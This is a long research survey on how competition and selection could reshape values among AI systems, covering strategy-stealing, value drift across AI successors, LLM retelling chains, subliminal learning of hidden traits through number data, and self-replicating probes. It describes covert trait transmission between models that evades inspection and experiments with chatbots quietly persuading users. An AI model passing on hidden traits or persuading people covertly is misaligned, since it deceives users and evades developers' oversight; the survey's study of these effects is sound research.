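Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, named this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from games in which an extra move can never hurt. If the second player had a strategy that always won such a game, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have such a strategy.

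In Christiano's looser version of the argument, people with equally capable AIs and similar resources could gain influence in any way that an AI with bad values could, and decide later how to use it. If people began with 99% of the world's resources, they should end up with about 99% of the influence over the future.

This can fail in several ways. Most obviously, people may not have AIs that are both as capable as the rival ones and truly on their side. People also care about the present. If they spent half their resources on living well now while the hostile AIs saved everything, people's share would fall from 99% to 98%. Christiano regards this as a one-time loss, because people could invest the remainder as well as anyone else. He is particularly concerned that some people will hand their resources to an AI they mistakenly think is a good choice, adding to the other side's share.

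One reader objected that an AI which respects its owner's wishes will also respect the owner's mistakes, and so lose to an AI that has no owner to obey. Christiano replied that the owner would tell it something like "make me money" rather than "start a car company", and would also tell it to keep the owner in control of the profits. That answers much of the objection, but the AI must then judge what being in control means when its owner can no longer follow what it is doing.

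### Values that are a handicap in themselves

In a July 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith supposes that people have solved the technical problem of alignment and asks what could still go wrong. He compares aligned AIs to a security guard hired to protect someone's children, whose work serves the parents' values. Similarly, human values could do well even if human workers were useless, as long as capable AIs worked for those values.

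Carlsmith then separates two problems that he thinks Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* treats as one. The first is an arms race in which both sides would rather have smaller arsenals and spend the savings on something else. They may fail to agree, but an agreement would benefit both. The second, which is harder to deal with, is a rival that likes the race.

Carlsmith's example is "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Burning a galaxy might get an agent to the next one 1% faster. A locust would do it without hesitating, while an agent that wanted to make paper clips would hesitate because it needs the galaxy for paper clips. Nobody could offer a locust anything in return for slowing down, and its rivals could copy its strategy only by destroying what they were competing for.

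More ordinary values, such as a refusal to lie or steal, can be handicaps too. An agent that cares about people has to protect their fragile bodies. Considering whether a plan is morally right takes time, and if the most effective plan involves a lot of suffering, only some agents will count that against it. Some values may also be easier to persuade others to adopt.

Carlsmith concedes that his method is a little unfair, since he can search through all possible values for the rival that does best, and such a rival may never appear. He also doubts that agents can be ranked on a single scale of competitiveness, because a shark beats a gorilla in water and loses to it on land. But he suspects there is a steady pressure towards locust-like values, because agents that come to value power for its own sake may have an edge over agents that want it for something else. The edge would presumably be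 small while everyone was still saving, and grow once the others started to spend.

A world of locusts might not be completely worthless. The locusts would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would probably be very intelligent. If any mind that can model itself is conscious, there would be plenty of consciousness. Carlsmith is less hopeful about pleasure and beauty, and notes that cooperation among the strong needn't include kindness to the weak.

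Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require considerable limits on competition, much as Bostrom did in 2004. That could mean forbidding people to create locust-like agents, or restricting reproduction and the settlement of space. He finds such control frightening, and mentions Cronus, the god who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him.

### The cost of staying the same

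An agent that postpones acting on its values has to make sure it still has them later. By then it may have redesigned itself hundreds of times, and its successors may be far more capable than it was. Checking that each successor wants the same things takes effort, and a cautious agent will turn down promising designs it can't check. An agent that is happy for any successor to flourish can skip the checks and accept those designs. Competition might therefore still act on values, by favouring agents that don't much mind if their values change.

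People make similar choices. Some give to charity while they are young because they fear they will lose the desire to, and some religious people avoid learning things that might weaken their faith. Both groups give up some wealth or knowledge to protect their values. On a larger scale, several countries have founded colonies that later broke away and became powerful enough to spread much of the parent country's culture.

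Suppose two lineages of AI start out equal in size and with the same values. The careful one checks its successors perfectly, which reduces its size relative to the other by 2% per generation. The careless one checks nothing, and in each generation 5% of its AIs that still hold the original values lose them. After 50 generations, there are about 36 careful AIs for every 100 careless ones, and only about 8 of those 100 still hold the original values. The careful lineage was right to check if it wanted its values to survive, but most of the resources now belong to AIs with different values.

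Selection wouldn't favour complete carelessness. If an agent's successors are nothing like it, it has no descendants in any useful sense, and they won't inherit its carelessness either. Some intermediate degree of loyalty should spread best, depending mostly on how many resources checking takes. The most tightly controlled human societies have not become the most powerful, which suggests that checking takes considerable resources for people. It could take far fewer for an AI that stored its goals separately from everything it learned, though today's language models don't store goals this way.

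If the disadvantage stays large, the same pressure would also erode an AI's obsession with paper clips. That makes permanent rule by one fanatical AI less likely. It is also a problem for any plan in which an AI competes on humanity's behalf for thousands of generations and then hands over what it gained, because the AI at the end might no longer have that goal.

### When nothing is left over

*Meditations on Moloch* describes a few rats that land on an island full of food. They eat, relax and make art, and their descendants multiply until food is scarce. One sect gives up art to spend more time foraging, and slightly more of its members survive. After enough generations, no rat makes art, and any sect that revives it soon dies out.

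Alexander thinks several things have protected people from the same fate. They have had spare resources, partly because human populations can't double overnight. They also have physical limits, so even a cruel slave owner has to let them sleep. Companies need customers and workers, governments need voters, and people can make agreements and enforce them.

Technology could weaken these protections, for example by replacing the workers whom companies now have to treat well. Digital minds that copied themselves until they earned only subsistence wages would have no slack.

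Strategy-stealing would preserve a rat's values but be of no use to it. A rat that loved art and could plan might forage until the food shortage was over, intending to make art afterwards. But any extra food soon leads to more rats, so the shortage would never end, and the rat would die still loving art without having made any.

Too little slack can also make competitors weaker. Alexander's *Studies On Slack* (Slate Star Codex, 2020) gives the example of eyeless animals that could evolve an eye in three steps. Each step adds a part that requires the animal to eat 1% more, and the parts are useless until all three are present. Under intense competition, an animal with one part always loses to an animal with none, so eyes never evolve. Where competition is weaker, such as on an isolated island, some animals with one part may survive long enough to have descendants with all three.

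An engineer who foresaw the eye could avoid this problem by building all three parts at once. But foresight isn't always enough. In Alexander's other example, a researcher could make a major discovery after several years of work, but their job is up for review every year. The researcher may know exactly what to do and still lose the job to a colleague with five fashionable papers.

The researcher can't solve this alone, but a university can, by granting tenure. If universities compete to produce the best research, and tenure helps, then universities that offer it should do better. So competition between groups can create slack within them, provided the groups can enforce rules on their members.

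This makes the rats' story less inevitable than it looks. However, groups would have only as much slack as helped them win. A group of AIs might give its researchers years of freedom because discoveries are valuable, but allow no time for music.

### How far a 1% handicap goes

Another of Alexander's imaginary planets has a solar flare once in an eon, which kills every animal without a shield. Shields increase an animal's energy needs by only 1%, but the time between flares is long enough for unshielded animals to almost completely replace shielded ones. The next flare then kills the unshielded animals.

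The same arithmetic applies to values. Suppose two lineages start out the same size, and one of them spends 1% of its growth on something it values, such as music. It doubles 99 times while its rival doubles 100 times. More generally, if a lineage spends a fraction c of its growth in this way, then after its rival has doubled n times, the rival is larger by a factor of:

2^(c × n)

After 1,000 doublings, the musical lineage is behind by 2^10, or 1,024 to 1. It has almost vanished.

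But nothing made of matter can double 1,000 times. After about 170 doublings, one kilogram would grow to 10^51 kilograms, on the order of a hundredth of all the ordinary matter in the visible universe. The musical lineage would then be only 1.7 doublings behind, a ratio of about 3.2 to 1, and would still have nearly a quarter of the two lineages' combined total.

Limited growth therefore limits this kind of selection, but it protects only values that slow growth very little. A lineage that gave up 5% of its growth for music would be behind by about 360 to 1 after the same 170 doublings, and one that gave up 10% would be behind by about 130,000 to 1. A lineage that put off music until growth ended would lose nothing, as long as it still valued music then.

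What happens after that depends on whether each lineage can defend its holdings. If it can, the ratio stays at 3.2 to 1, and both can use their holdings as they like from then on. If they can seize each other's holdings, or have to compete again whenever a machine wears out, selection continues even without growth. If the rival's lead then increases by 1% each time the machines are replaced, it will reach about 3,400 to 1 after 700 replacements.

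A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defenders have the advantage in space at perhaps 80%, and so estimated that ignoring locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith had said in the talk that people often tell him they are confident on this question, which seemed to surprise him. The 80% figure is little more than a guess, because nobody has fought a war between stars.

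Good defences also wouldn't remove every advantage of haste. The same commenter worried that a race to launch the first space probes would favour those who didn't stop to reflect. Selection might be strongest at the frontier of expansion. If physics allows a collapse of empty space that spreads from a single point, someone with few resources could destroy everything.

### Why did the music stop?

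Music-making could disappear over the next thousand years in several ways. Minds that love music might leave fewer copies of themselves until none remain. Most minds might still love it but save their resources until it is safe to stop competing, which never happens. Or competition might end early, and the love of music might disappear through chance copying errors that nothing corrects.

These explanations call for different remedies. If the music lovers were only waiting for a lasting truce, one would bring the music back. If selection had already removed them, a truce would come too late unless somebody had kept an old copy. If the music was lost by chance, more accurate copying would have helped, but more competition would have helped only if music made its lovers more successful.

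To find out whether competing agents have lost a value or have only stopped acting on it, researchers could give some of them resources that they had to spend at once and couldn't use to compete. Agents that still loved music would presumably make some. The agents would have to believe the offer, since any that suspected a trick might go on behaving as if they were competing.

Researchers can distinguish selection from chance by starting many separate populations with the same mixture of values. Chance will move the populations in different directions, and small ones most. Selection will move most of them the same way, and will usually remove values faster the more they reduce copying. Biased transmission can also move them all the same way, so researchers should pick parents at random in some populations to see what changes without selection.

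The market experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues couldn't test strategy-stealing, because its agents had no way to plan ahead. A new version could give agents a goal that costs them money, such as showing their working in full. It could also tell the agents in half the populations that competition will end after 25 rounds and that they can then spend their profits however they like.

If selection reaches only behaviour, agents that know the contest will end should stop showing their working during it and start again afterwards. If they don't start again, the goal was probably lost when the model rewrote their instructions. Researchers could then repeat the experiment with contests of 100 or 500 rounds to test how long a goal can last without being acted on. They could also let agents pay to check their successors' instructions, and see whether the agents that pay go bankrupt more often.

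## What happens to ideas and values passed on through AI systems

Human values could change long before AIs compete for anything, because people already learn from AI systems, write with them and let them choose what people read. Brinkmann and colleagues expect this machine culture to change how ideas vary, how they are passed on and which ones are selected, and researchers can already test much of this.

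### New moves in an old game

The best evidence that AI can widen a culture comes from the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, partly with a move that it estimated a human would play once in 10,000 times. Brinkmann and colleagues describe research that used a superhuman program to rate professional players' decisions. The quality of those decisions had hardly changed between 1950 and 2016, but it rose soon after the match. Players copied AlphaGo's new moves, and they also began to try moves unlike both those and the moves of earlier players.

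Go players, though, soon learn whether a new move is any good, because each game has a winner. Parents have no comparable way to learn whether a chatbot's advice about discipline is better than a grandmother's. We therefore can't infer much from Go about whether AI would improve manners or morals.

Selection is harder to study, because people and algorithms respond to each other. Twitter's "Who to follow" feature mostly helped users who were already popular. Feeds designed to hold attention can favour posts that provoke outrage or disgust, and writers who notice this may write more of them. Researchers at first blamed algorithms for enclosing people in "filter bubbles", but later work found that users' own choices also mattered. Brinkmann and colleagues say that measuring how much machines contribute to a cultural change is an open problem.

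### The telephone game

Transmission is easier to isolate because researchers can use transmission chains like those in which invented languages became more regular. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, people who retell stories in such chains preserve negative details better than positive ones, social details better than non-social ones, and stereotype-consistent details better than inconsistent ones.

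In 2023 Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield asked ChatGPT to summarize stories from these experiments and found many of the same preferences in its summaries. This is unsurprising in a model trained on human writing, and it suggests that AI would often strengthen habits people already have.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran longer chains, in which each model's output became the next one's input for 50 steps. They had six language models rephrase 20 texts written by people, continue them or write something inspired by them. They ran every combination five times and measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts became.

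They were looking for attractors, states towards which texts move from many different starting points. To find them, they fitted a straight line to each set of chains:

final value = I + s × initial value

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process moves the value toward I / (1 − s), the attractor's position. The attractor's strength is 1 − s. Suppose we measure a text's difficulty in years of schooling, and I is 6 and s is 0.5, which puts the attractor at 12 years. A text that starts at 20 years will fall to 16 after one chain, 14 after two and 13 after three, while a text that starts at 8 years will rise to 10, 11 and 11.5.

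Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor in this sense. Toxicity fell quickly to almost nothing. Attractors were stronger when models had more freedom, as when they continued a text instead of rephrasing it. GPT-3.5 tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o mini tended to lengthen them. In one task, Mistral's texts were less toxic than those of a small Llama model after one step but clearly more toxic after nine, so someone testing only single answers would have chosen the wrong model for a long chain.

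Those models are now very old. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, used Gemini 3.0 Flash and ran each 100-step chain 100 times. The chains started with an invented news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries, which contained 26 facts. About nine facts survived on average, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. The city's name always survived, but percentages, quotations and expressions of doubt usually disappeared within a few retellings.

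This is partly because the instructions told each model to pass on "the important parts". People given the same instruction would presumably drop the percentages too. The result of another of their experiments is harder to attribute to the instructions. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten short texts with the same facts about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very hesitant to absolutely certain. Their assertiveness ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 10. After 100 retellings, the hesitant texts had become more confident and the confident ones more hesitant, and all ten averaged close to 4.4.

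Disagreement was often lost as well. One text described three views about how organisations should handle personal data. On average, fewer than one of the three views survived to the end, and only 59% of the final texts still acknowledged trade-offs. The models tended to replace statements about who believed what with a tidy framework, often with numbered points, but they seldom took a side. When a text contained arguments for and against a policy, both sides survived about equally well, though strong arguments on either side survived better than weak ones.

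Readers found the retold versions more polished and credible than the originals, but they remembered fewer facts from them and saw less balance in them. If readers share what seems most credible, their choices could reinforce the losses from retelling.

### Why this isn't drift

As in the chains of human learners, every text has exactly one successor, so selection between texts can't explain these changes. The variance between the ten versions of the sweetener text fell by 98.5%, and texts from both ends of the scale moved towards the same place. This regular change is biased transmission rather than strict drift, because chance alone would have moved the texts apart or scattered them around their starting points.

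A bias too weak to notice in any one step can have a large effect over many steps. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* reports that each learner of an invented language had only a slight tendency to make it more regular, yet the language gradually lost all its unpredictable variation as it passed along chains of learners.

Whether we call this selection depends on what we count. If we count the separate arguments inside a text, it is selection, because strong arguments leave more copies than weak ones. Ghafouri and Ferrara found that this advantage was small or absent when each argument was passed on alone, and appeared mostly when four arguments competed for space in one text.

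### Rare things disappear first

A writer who takes ideas from AI may produce a better story while making stories as a whole more alike. In a 2024 experiment, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had about 300 people write very short stories, some with access to story ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative on average, and less creative writers gained the most. But those stories were also more alike than stories written without help. Each writer had a good reason to accept the ideas but couldn't see the effect on the whole collection.

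This was a single short task with an old model, so it can't show whether literature is narrowing. How people divide the work with AI may also matter. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) sets out a way to study this, with a person doing one of four jobs (planning, writing, reviewing or revising) and AI doing the other three.

Variety can also shrink inside the models. Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, sometimes on purpose and sometimes because the web contains so much of it. When each generation learns only from the previous one's output, unusual material tends to vanish and the output narrows towards what was most common, an effect researchers call model collapse.

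Strict drift does play a part here. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain folk custom, and each new model learns from 1,000 documents that the previous model wrote. Even if every model reproduces the frequencies in its training data perfectly, the custom has a 37% chance of being absent from the next sample. After ten generations, the chance that it has disappeared is about 84%. A custom mentioned in half of the documents would run no real risk of disappearing in that time.

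Bias makes the loss worse, and larger samples would not correct it as they would sampling error. If each model mentions the custom 10% less often than its training data did, the custom's expected frequency falls to about 35% of the original after ten generations.

Keeping human writing in the training data helps with both, because it allows a lost custom to return. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites research on this remedy. The remedy depends on a supply of writing that AI hasn't already influenced, and Brinkmann and colleagues think that human and machine text will become harder to separate.

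### A preference hidden in numbers

Models can also pass on traits through data that seem unrelated to those traits. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect, which they called subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a preference, for example for owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the numbers and used them to train a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model. The student then named owls as its favourite animal more often. Some harmful tendencies passed from teacher to student in a similar way.

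Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment and extended it to actors and politicians. In their most striking example, a student trained on data from a Trump-loving teacher named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on data from an ordinary teacher. Inspecting the numbers would hardly have revealed a teacher's preference. A simple classifier trained to separate a panda-loving teacher's lists from ordinary ones did little better than chance.

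But the effect was uneven. One of the three models, Ministral, showed almost no effect. Some students became less likely to name the teacher's favourite, as happened with dogs and elephants. Chess moves transmitted preferences less well than numbers did.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, think subliminal learning is fragile. LoRA saves computing resources by leaving a model's weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. In their experiments, the effect appeared at some sizes of this addition, weakened when it was larger or smaller, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the standing instructions at the top of a conversation. In one case, a student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the instructions used in its training and 13% without them, compared with 9% for the original model.

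This is reassuring for developers who retrain whole models, but it doesn't rule out the effect elsewhere. Cloud and colleagues found it in GPT-4.1 using OpenAI's training service, whose method OpenAI hasn't published. Training a model on data from a different model family offers only partial protection. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), a Qwen model that had been told it was GPT produced 100,000 training examples with every mention of the name removed. A Gemma model trained on them ranked GPT first when asked about its own identity. Preferences for animals and plants transferred more weakly between the two families.

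How long such a trait lasts matters most for evolution. Vo and colleagues trained three chains of ten models. Each model started as a fresh copy of the same original and learned only from numbers its predecessor generated. The teachers mentioned owls in every answer. The first students did so in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%, while the original model never did. After the first step, the rate fell by about a tenth per generation. Vo and colleagues had picked two of the three teachers because their output was easy to use, so other chains might lose the trait sooner.

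When tested without the usual standing instructions, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but their measured internal activity was still shifted toward the teacher's. A developer who tested only their answers could have concluded the preference was gone.

Subliminal learning is a form of horizontal transmission, since one model can acquire a trait from another without inheriting its weights. In these experiments the trait fades without selection for it, like the unused text in Hintze's lineages. It could last if it also made developers more likely to choose a model's output as training data.

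### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

All this matters more for human values because chatbots can change people's minds in open argument. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with professional canvassers, champion debaters and others in nearly 19,000 conversations. AI was reliably more persuasive than the experts, mainly because it could produce more information faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

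Covert influence seems to be much weaker than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21.

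Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make people sit through an argument. Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* and argues that the superhuman persuasion found in studies hasn't appeared in the real world, although campaigns and intelligence agencies could use it.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that a chatbot could quietly change a country's convictions in a few months. They are weaker evidence about slow changes in norms. People usually have an opinion about a disputed policy and hear the other side from friends and the news. But they may have no firm opinion about how blunt an apology should be or what a bedtime story should be about, and nobody campaigns on either. The experiment also lasted only eight weeks. If the 1-point effect recurred every eight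 weeks, it would add up to 6.5 points in a year, but it might equally well level off or fade, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

### How a small bias could move a norm

A parent who asks a chatbot for a bedtime story for "my daughter" hasn't said whether the girl likes astronomy or animals. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026) examines how the stories change when the word is "son" instead. Any one story may be good, and the parent can't see the pattern because it appears only when someone compares many stories. It can arise without anyone at the company intending it, since models can pick up such patterns from their training text.

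Human storytellers are biased too, but their biases vary from person to person. Suppose 10,000 teachers each slant their lessons by about 5 points on some scale, in random directions. Most of the slants cancel out, and the average is typically about 0.05 points from neutral. If one chatbot with a slant of 1 point taught all the same pupils, it would move the average 20 times as far, even though it would be less slanted than nearly all the teachers. Real teachers share some biases, so the actual difference would be smaller.

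Whether the norm keeps moving depends on what opposes the change. On a hypothetical scale from 0 to 100 for how strongly people feel that adults should live near their parents, the average is 70 and the advice of the most popular chatbots reflects a value of 40. If contact with AI closes 1% of the remaining gap each year and nothing opposes it, the average will be about 58 after fifty years. If families and neighbours also pull people back towards 70, closing 4% of the remaining distance to 70 each year, the average will settle at 64, a fifth of the way from 70 to the chatbots' position.

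More generally, suppose that each year AI closes a share a of the gap between a norm and the AI's position, while other influences close a share b of the gap between the norm and their own position. The norm then settles a / (a + b) of the way from their position to the AI's. Even a tiny bias can therefore move a norm halfway to the AI's position if the opposing influence is just as tiny. This is most likely for norms that people seldom discuss, or where AI has replaced the older people who used to pass them on.

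The example assumes that the chatbots agree with each other. Brinkmann and colleagues think market forces might leave only a few similar models, which would add to the loss of cultural variety that worries Hanson. They also consider the opposite possibility, that personalised AIs confirm what each user already believes until people no longer share a view of the world. Norms would then diverge, though the average across everyone might not change.

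### Measuring it over years

A study of this would need to follow norms for years and include some that nobody disputes. Researchers could randomly assign whole schools or towns to chatbots that differ in some harmless habit, such as how directly they suggest turning down an invitation. The researchers would record people's views beforehand and later observe how those people behave with no AI present. Otherwise, they might only measure how often people paste in a chatbot's words.

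If towns with the same chatbot moved towards its habit, that would suggest biased transmission, but if they moved in different directions, chance or local events would be the better explanation. Some towns should let people switch chatbots, because users who switch to one that already matches their views could make it look as though the chatbots had changed those views.

A simple comparison needs about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-percentage-point change on a yes-or-no question, and more if people in the same town influence one another. If the change grew to 5 points over several years, about 1,600 per group would be enough. A longer study could therefore need fewer people, and only a long study can show whether the effect grows.

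Finally, researchers could take the chatbots away. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) describes a similar laboratory test for problem-solving, in which chains of people learn from earlier participants. Some chains begin with an AI that uses a strategy people find counterintuitive. The researchers predicted that even the last generation in those chains would do better than people in all-human chains. To run a similar test for norms, researchers could study children who had never used the chatbot but had grown up among people who had.

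## What bodies and distance add for self-reproducing machines

A chatbot's habits can spread through its users or through other models, but somebody else has to build the computers. A machine that built more machines would make its own hardware. It would multiply more slowly than software, and its descendants might end up too far apart for anyone to update or recall. Nobody has built such a machine, so most claims about how it would evolve rest on theory and engineering studies.

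### A description used twice

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could reproduce, despite an apparent paradox. To build a copy of itself, the machine needs a complete description of itself. But the description is part of the machine, so it would have to contain a description of the description, and so on forever.

Von Neumann avoided this by using the description in two ways. In the design presented in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata* (Burks, 1969), the machine carries its description on a tape. It reads the tape as instructions and builds the machine they describe, which has no tape yet. It then makes a second tape, copies the marks onto it and attaches it to the new machine. As *From Idea to Reality* points out, the machine doesn't interpret the marks while copying them, so the description never has to describe itself. Living cells similarly read DNA to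 make proteins and copy it for their daughter cells.

There are simpler ways to make something copy itself than von Neumann's design, but according to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, he wanted to know what a machine would need in order to evolve. If a mark on the machine's tape changes, the machine builds a different offspring and passes the changed mark on to it.

### The parts it can't make

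Von Neumann first imagined his self-reproducing machine floating on a lake full of spare parts, such as switches, girders and sensors. A real machine would have to make these parts or get them from someone. Closure is the extent to which a machine system can supply what it needs to reproduce. *Are self replicating machines feasible* stresses that these needs include the tools for making the parts.

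The most detailed early study of closure is NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), which proposed a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon. For each thing the factory needed, designers would ask whether the factory could make it at all, make enough of it, and make it fast enough.

The study estimated that such a factory could supply more than 90% of its own materials by processing 2 to 14 kilograms of lunar soil per kilogram of product. Supplying all of them would take 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product for a design that used 18 chemical elements, and 2,984 kilograms for one that used 84, because some elements are very rare on the Moon. The study therefore suggested importing the last 5–10% from Earth as "vitamins".

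Vitamins, the parts a self-copying factory has to import, are cheap at first. A 100-ton factory that makes 95% of its own mass needs 5 tons of imports for each copy, which adds up to about 5,000 tons after ten doublings and more than 5 million after twenty. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) reaches a similar conclusion about computer chips, which would become too expensive to launch within a few decades. It proposes starting with crude machines on the Moon and gradually working up to making chips there.

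Incomplete closure also lets people control the copying. If only one company can supply the chips, it can stop the copying by refusing to send more. A factory could therefore still be under a breeder regime when it makes 95% of itself, but might not be once it makes 100%.

Present machines are far from full closure. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) presents a design for a small spacecraft that could reproduce an estimated 70% of its mass, using chips brought from Earth. RepRap, a 3D printer intended to make its own parts, has been built, but *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) reports that its first version could print only half of its plastic parts and none of its metal parts or electronics.

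Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a plant that the Japanese company Fanuc planned to open in 1980 to make robots, with robots doing most of the work and 100 people supervising. But making robots from purchased steel and electronics is much easier than starting with ore. In *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (Centauri Dreams, 2026), the writer asks whether anyone has worked out every step of even one simple process, such as turning iron from meteorites into finished machine parts without supplies from Earth.

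The world economy already makes everything it needs to grow, with people doing part of the work. NASA's study described an industrialised country as a kind of growing organism made of people and machines. If AI took over the human jobs, machines could achieve closure on Earth, meaning they could make everything they need to reproduce. Nobody would have to design a compact self-copying factory.

Such an economy might not reproduce in the sense that matters for selection. Metzger and colleagues avoid the word "self-replicator" for their lunar industry because one site might make all the chips and another the alloys. An industry like that could grow a millionfold without offspring or rivals. Selection might still act on the designs and firms inside it. But chips from home would take too long to reach a settlement at another star, so each settlement would need the whole industry, which would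 make it much more like an organism.

### What changes when a copy has a body

A company can start a thousand copies of a model within minutes if it has enough computers. In the fastest case that Metzger and colleagues modelled, 41 tons of equipment sent to the Moon grew roughly a thousandfold, to 40,000 tons, in about two decades.

Selection takes longer when machines copy themselves more slowly. A variant that leaves 1% more copies per generation than its rivals takes about 70 generations to double in number relative to them. That is 70 weeks for software that copies itself weekly, but 70,000 years for an interstellar probe that needs 500 years to travel and 500 years to build its successors.

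Differences between machines may last longer than differences between programs, however, which would give selection more time to act on them. If one company's software improves, its rivals can often copy the improvement and install it everywhere at once. A factory can receive a better design just as quickly, but it must then rebuild itself, and it may lack the right materials or tools.

Bodies also change who does the selecting. The owner of a computer can delete a program, but to stop a self-sufficient factory, its owner would have to reach it and overpower it. If the factory could defend its mine and power supply, it might survive for a long time without being the most efficient of its kind, unlike a program competing for rented computers. It would still have to keep rebuilding itself, because its machines would wear out.

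### Would copying errors stop the probes?

In 1983 the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman warned that self-copying space probes might mutate and consume the galaxy. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that copying errors would more likely make the probes break down, which could explain why we have not seen any from other civilisations.

His argument begins with ribosomes, the structures in cells that make proteins. Ribosomes are partly made of protein, so inaccurate ribosomes may make even worse ones. A probe's tools could deteriorate in the same way, even if the probe's description of itself stayed perfect. For example, a slightly crooked drill would make crooked parts, including parts for the next drill.

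Kowald illustrates this with a simple model in which each generation works only 95% as well as its parent. After n generations, a probe's functional status S and the time T it needs to build a successor are:

S = 0.95ⁿ and T = 425 / (S − 0.1) years

T starts at 500 years and grows as S falls. After 45 generations S drops below 0.1, and the probes can no longer reproduce. If stars are 5 light years apart, the probes never get farther than 225 light years from home.

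Kowald chose the 5% figure for illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. With a loss of 0.01% per generation, the probes would last about 23,000 generations and could travel 115,000 light years, roughly the width of the Milky Way.

The model also assumes that errors can only accumulate. If each generation instead adds an amount a of new error and inherits a share b of its parent's error, the error settles at a / (1 − b) as long as b is less than 1. For example, if a is 5 units and b is one half, the error never exceeds 10 units if the first probe starts below that. Living cells stay accurate enough to avoid runaway error, and Kowald agrees that a probe could too.

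His main argument is that nobody would want to build such a probe. Engineers with limited lifespans would care mostly about nearby stars, so they would accept less accurate probes that reproduced faster. This is plausible for some engineers, but it would have to hold for every civilisation, including any run by long-lived AIs, to explain why no probes have reached us.

In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, Ellery (2025) replies that error-correcting codes could protect the description, while precise measurement and calibration could keep the machinery accurate. Designers could also limit the number of generations, as the body limits how many times many of its cells can divide. Measurement is the most direct answer to the crooked drill, because a probe could check its parts against something that doesn't wear out, such as a wavelength of light.

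In *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, Wiley (2011) compares runaway probes to cancer. Exploring the galaxy would take about 100 billion copies, one for each star. A human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer. Wiley concludes that the risk for the whole galaxy would be about 100,000 times smaller than for one person, even without better engineering.

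That comparison assumes that probes would prevent errors as well as cells do, but cells have been through hundreds of millions of years of selection against cancer. A tumour also usually dies with its host, while a runaway probe could keep spreading.

Some mutants might live by attacking other probes, though the arguments for and against this rest on models and analogies. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022) model such attacks with predator-prey equations in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, and suggest that repeated mutation could produce many species of probe. Ellery notes that in such models the populations rise and fall without dying out. Wiley doubts that predators could catch probes spreading outward in every direction, since the predators would also have to stop and reproduce.

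The probes would break down if Kowald is right and stay the same if Ellery is right. In either case, they wouldn't evolve much by accident, because that would require errors to escape correction and reach later generations without stopping reproduction. Probes that redesigned themselves on purpose could still evolve.

### Can a program control its own hardware?

Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of AI Safety Camp, argues that no internal program could fully control selection. Ellen sees evolution as a physical process, whereas programmers often think of it as a slow algorithm that a clever AI could replace with a better one. Any lasting arrangement of matter, such as a circuit or the layout of a refinery, affects its surroundings, and arrangements whose effects help to preserve or multiply them become more common.

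On this view, even a singleton would contain a population of parts spread across mines, power plants, chip factories and data centres, and selection would act on differences between the parts. Ellen expects the system to drift towards whatever conditions its hardware needs, conditions that could be lethal to people.

Ellen is right that software can't abolish selection among physical things, but many physical differences aren't inherited. Suppose an impurity makes one batch of chips last 10% longer. A larger share of that batch will still be working in ten years, but the factory makes new chips from its recipe, not from the old chips. Unless somebody changes the recipe, the advantage disappears when the batch wears out.

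Self-reproducing machines can pass on differences through their recipes, machine tools and built-in software. Even so, an AI would only have to reverse harmful inherited changes faster than they spread, not predict every effect of every part.

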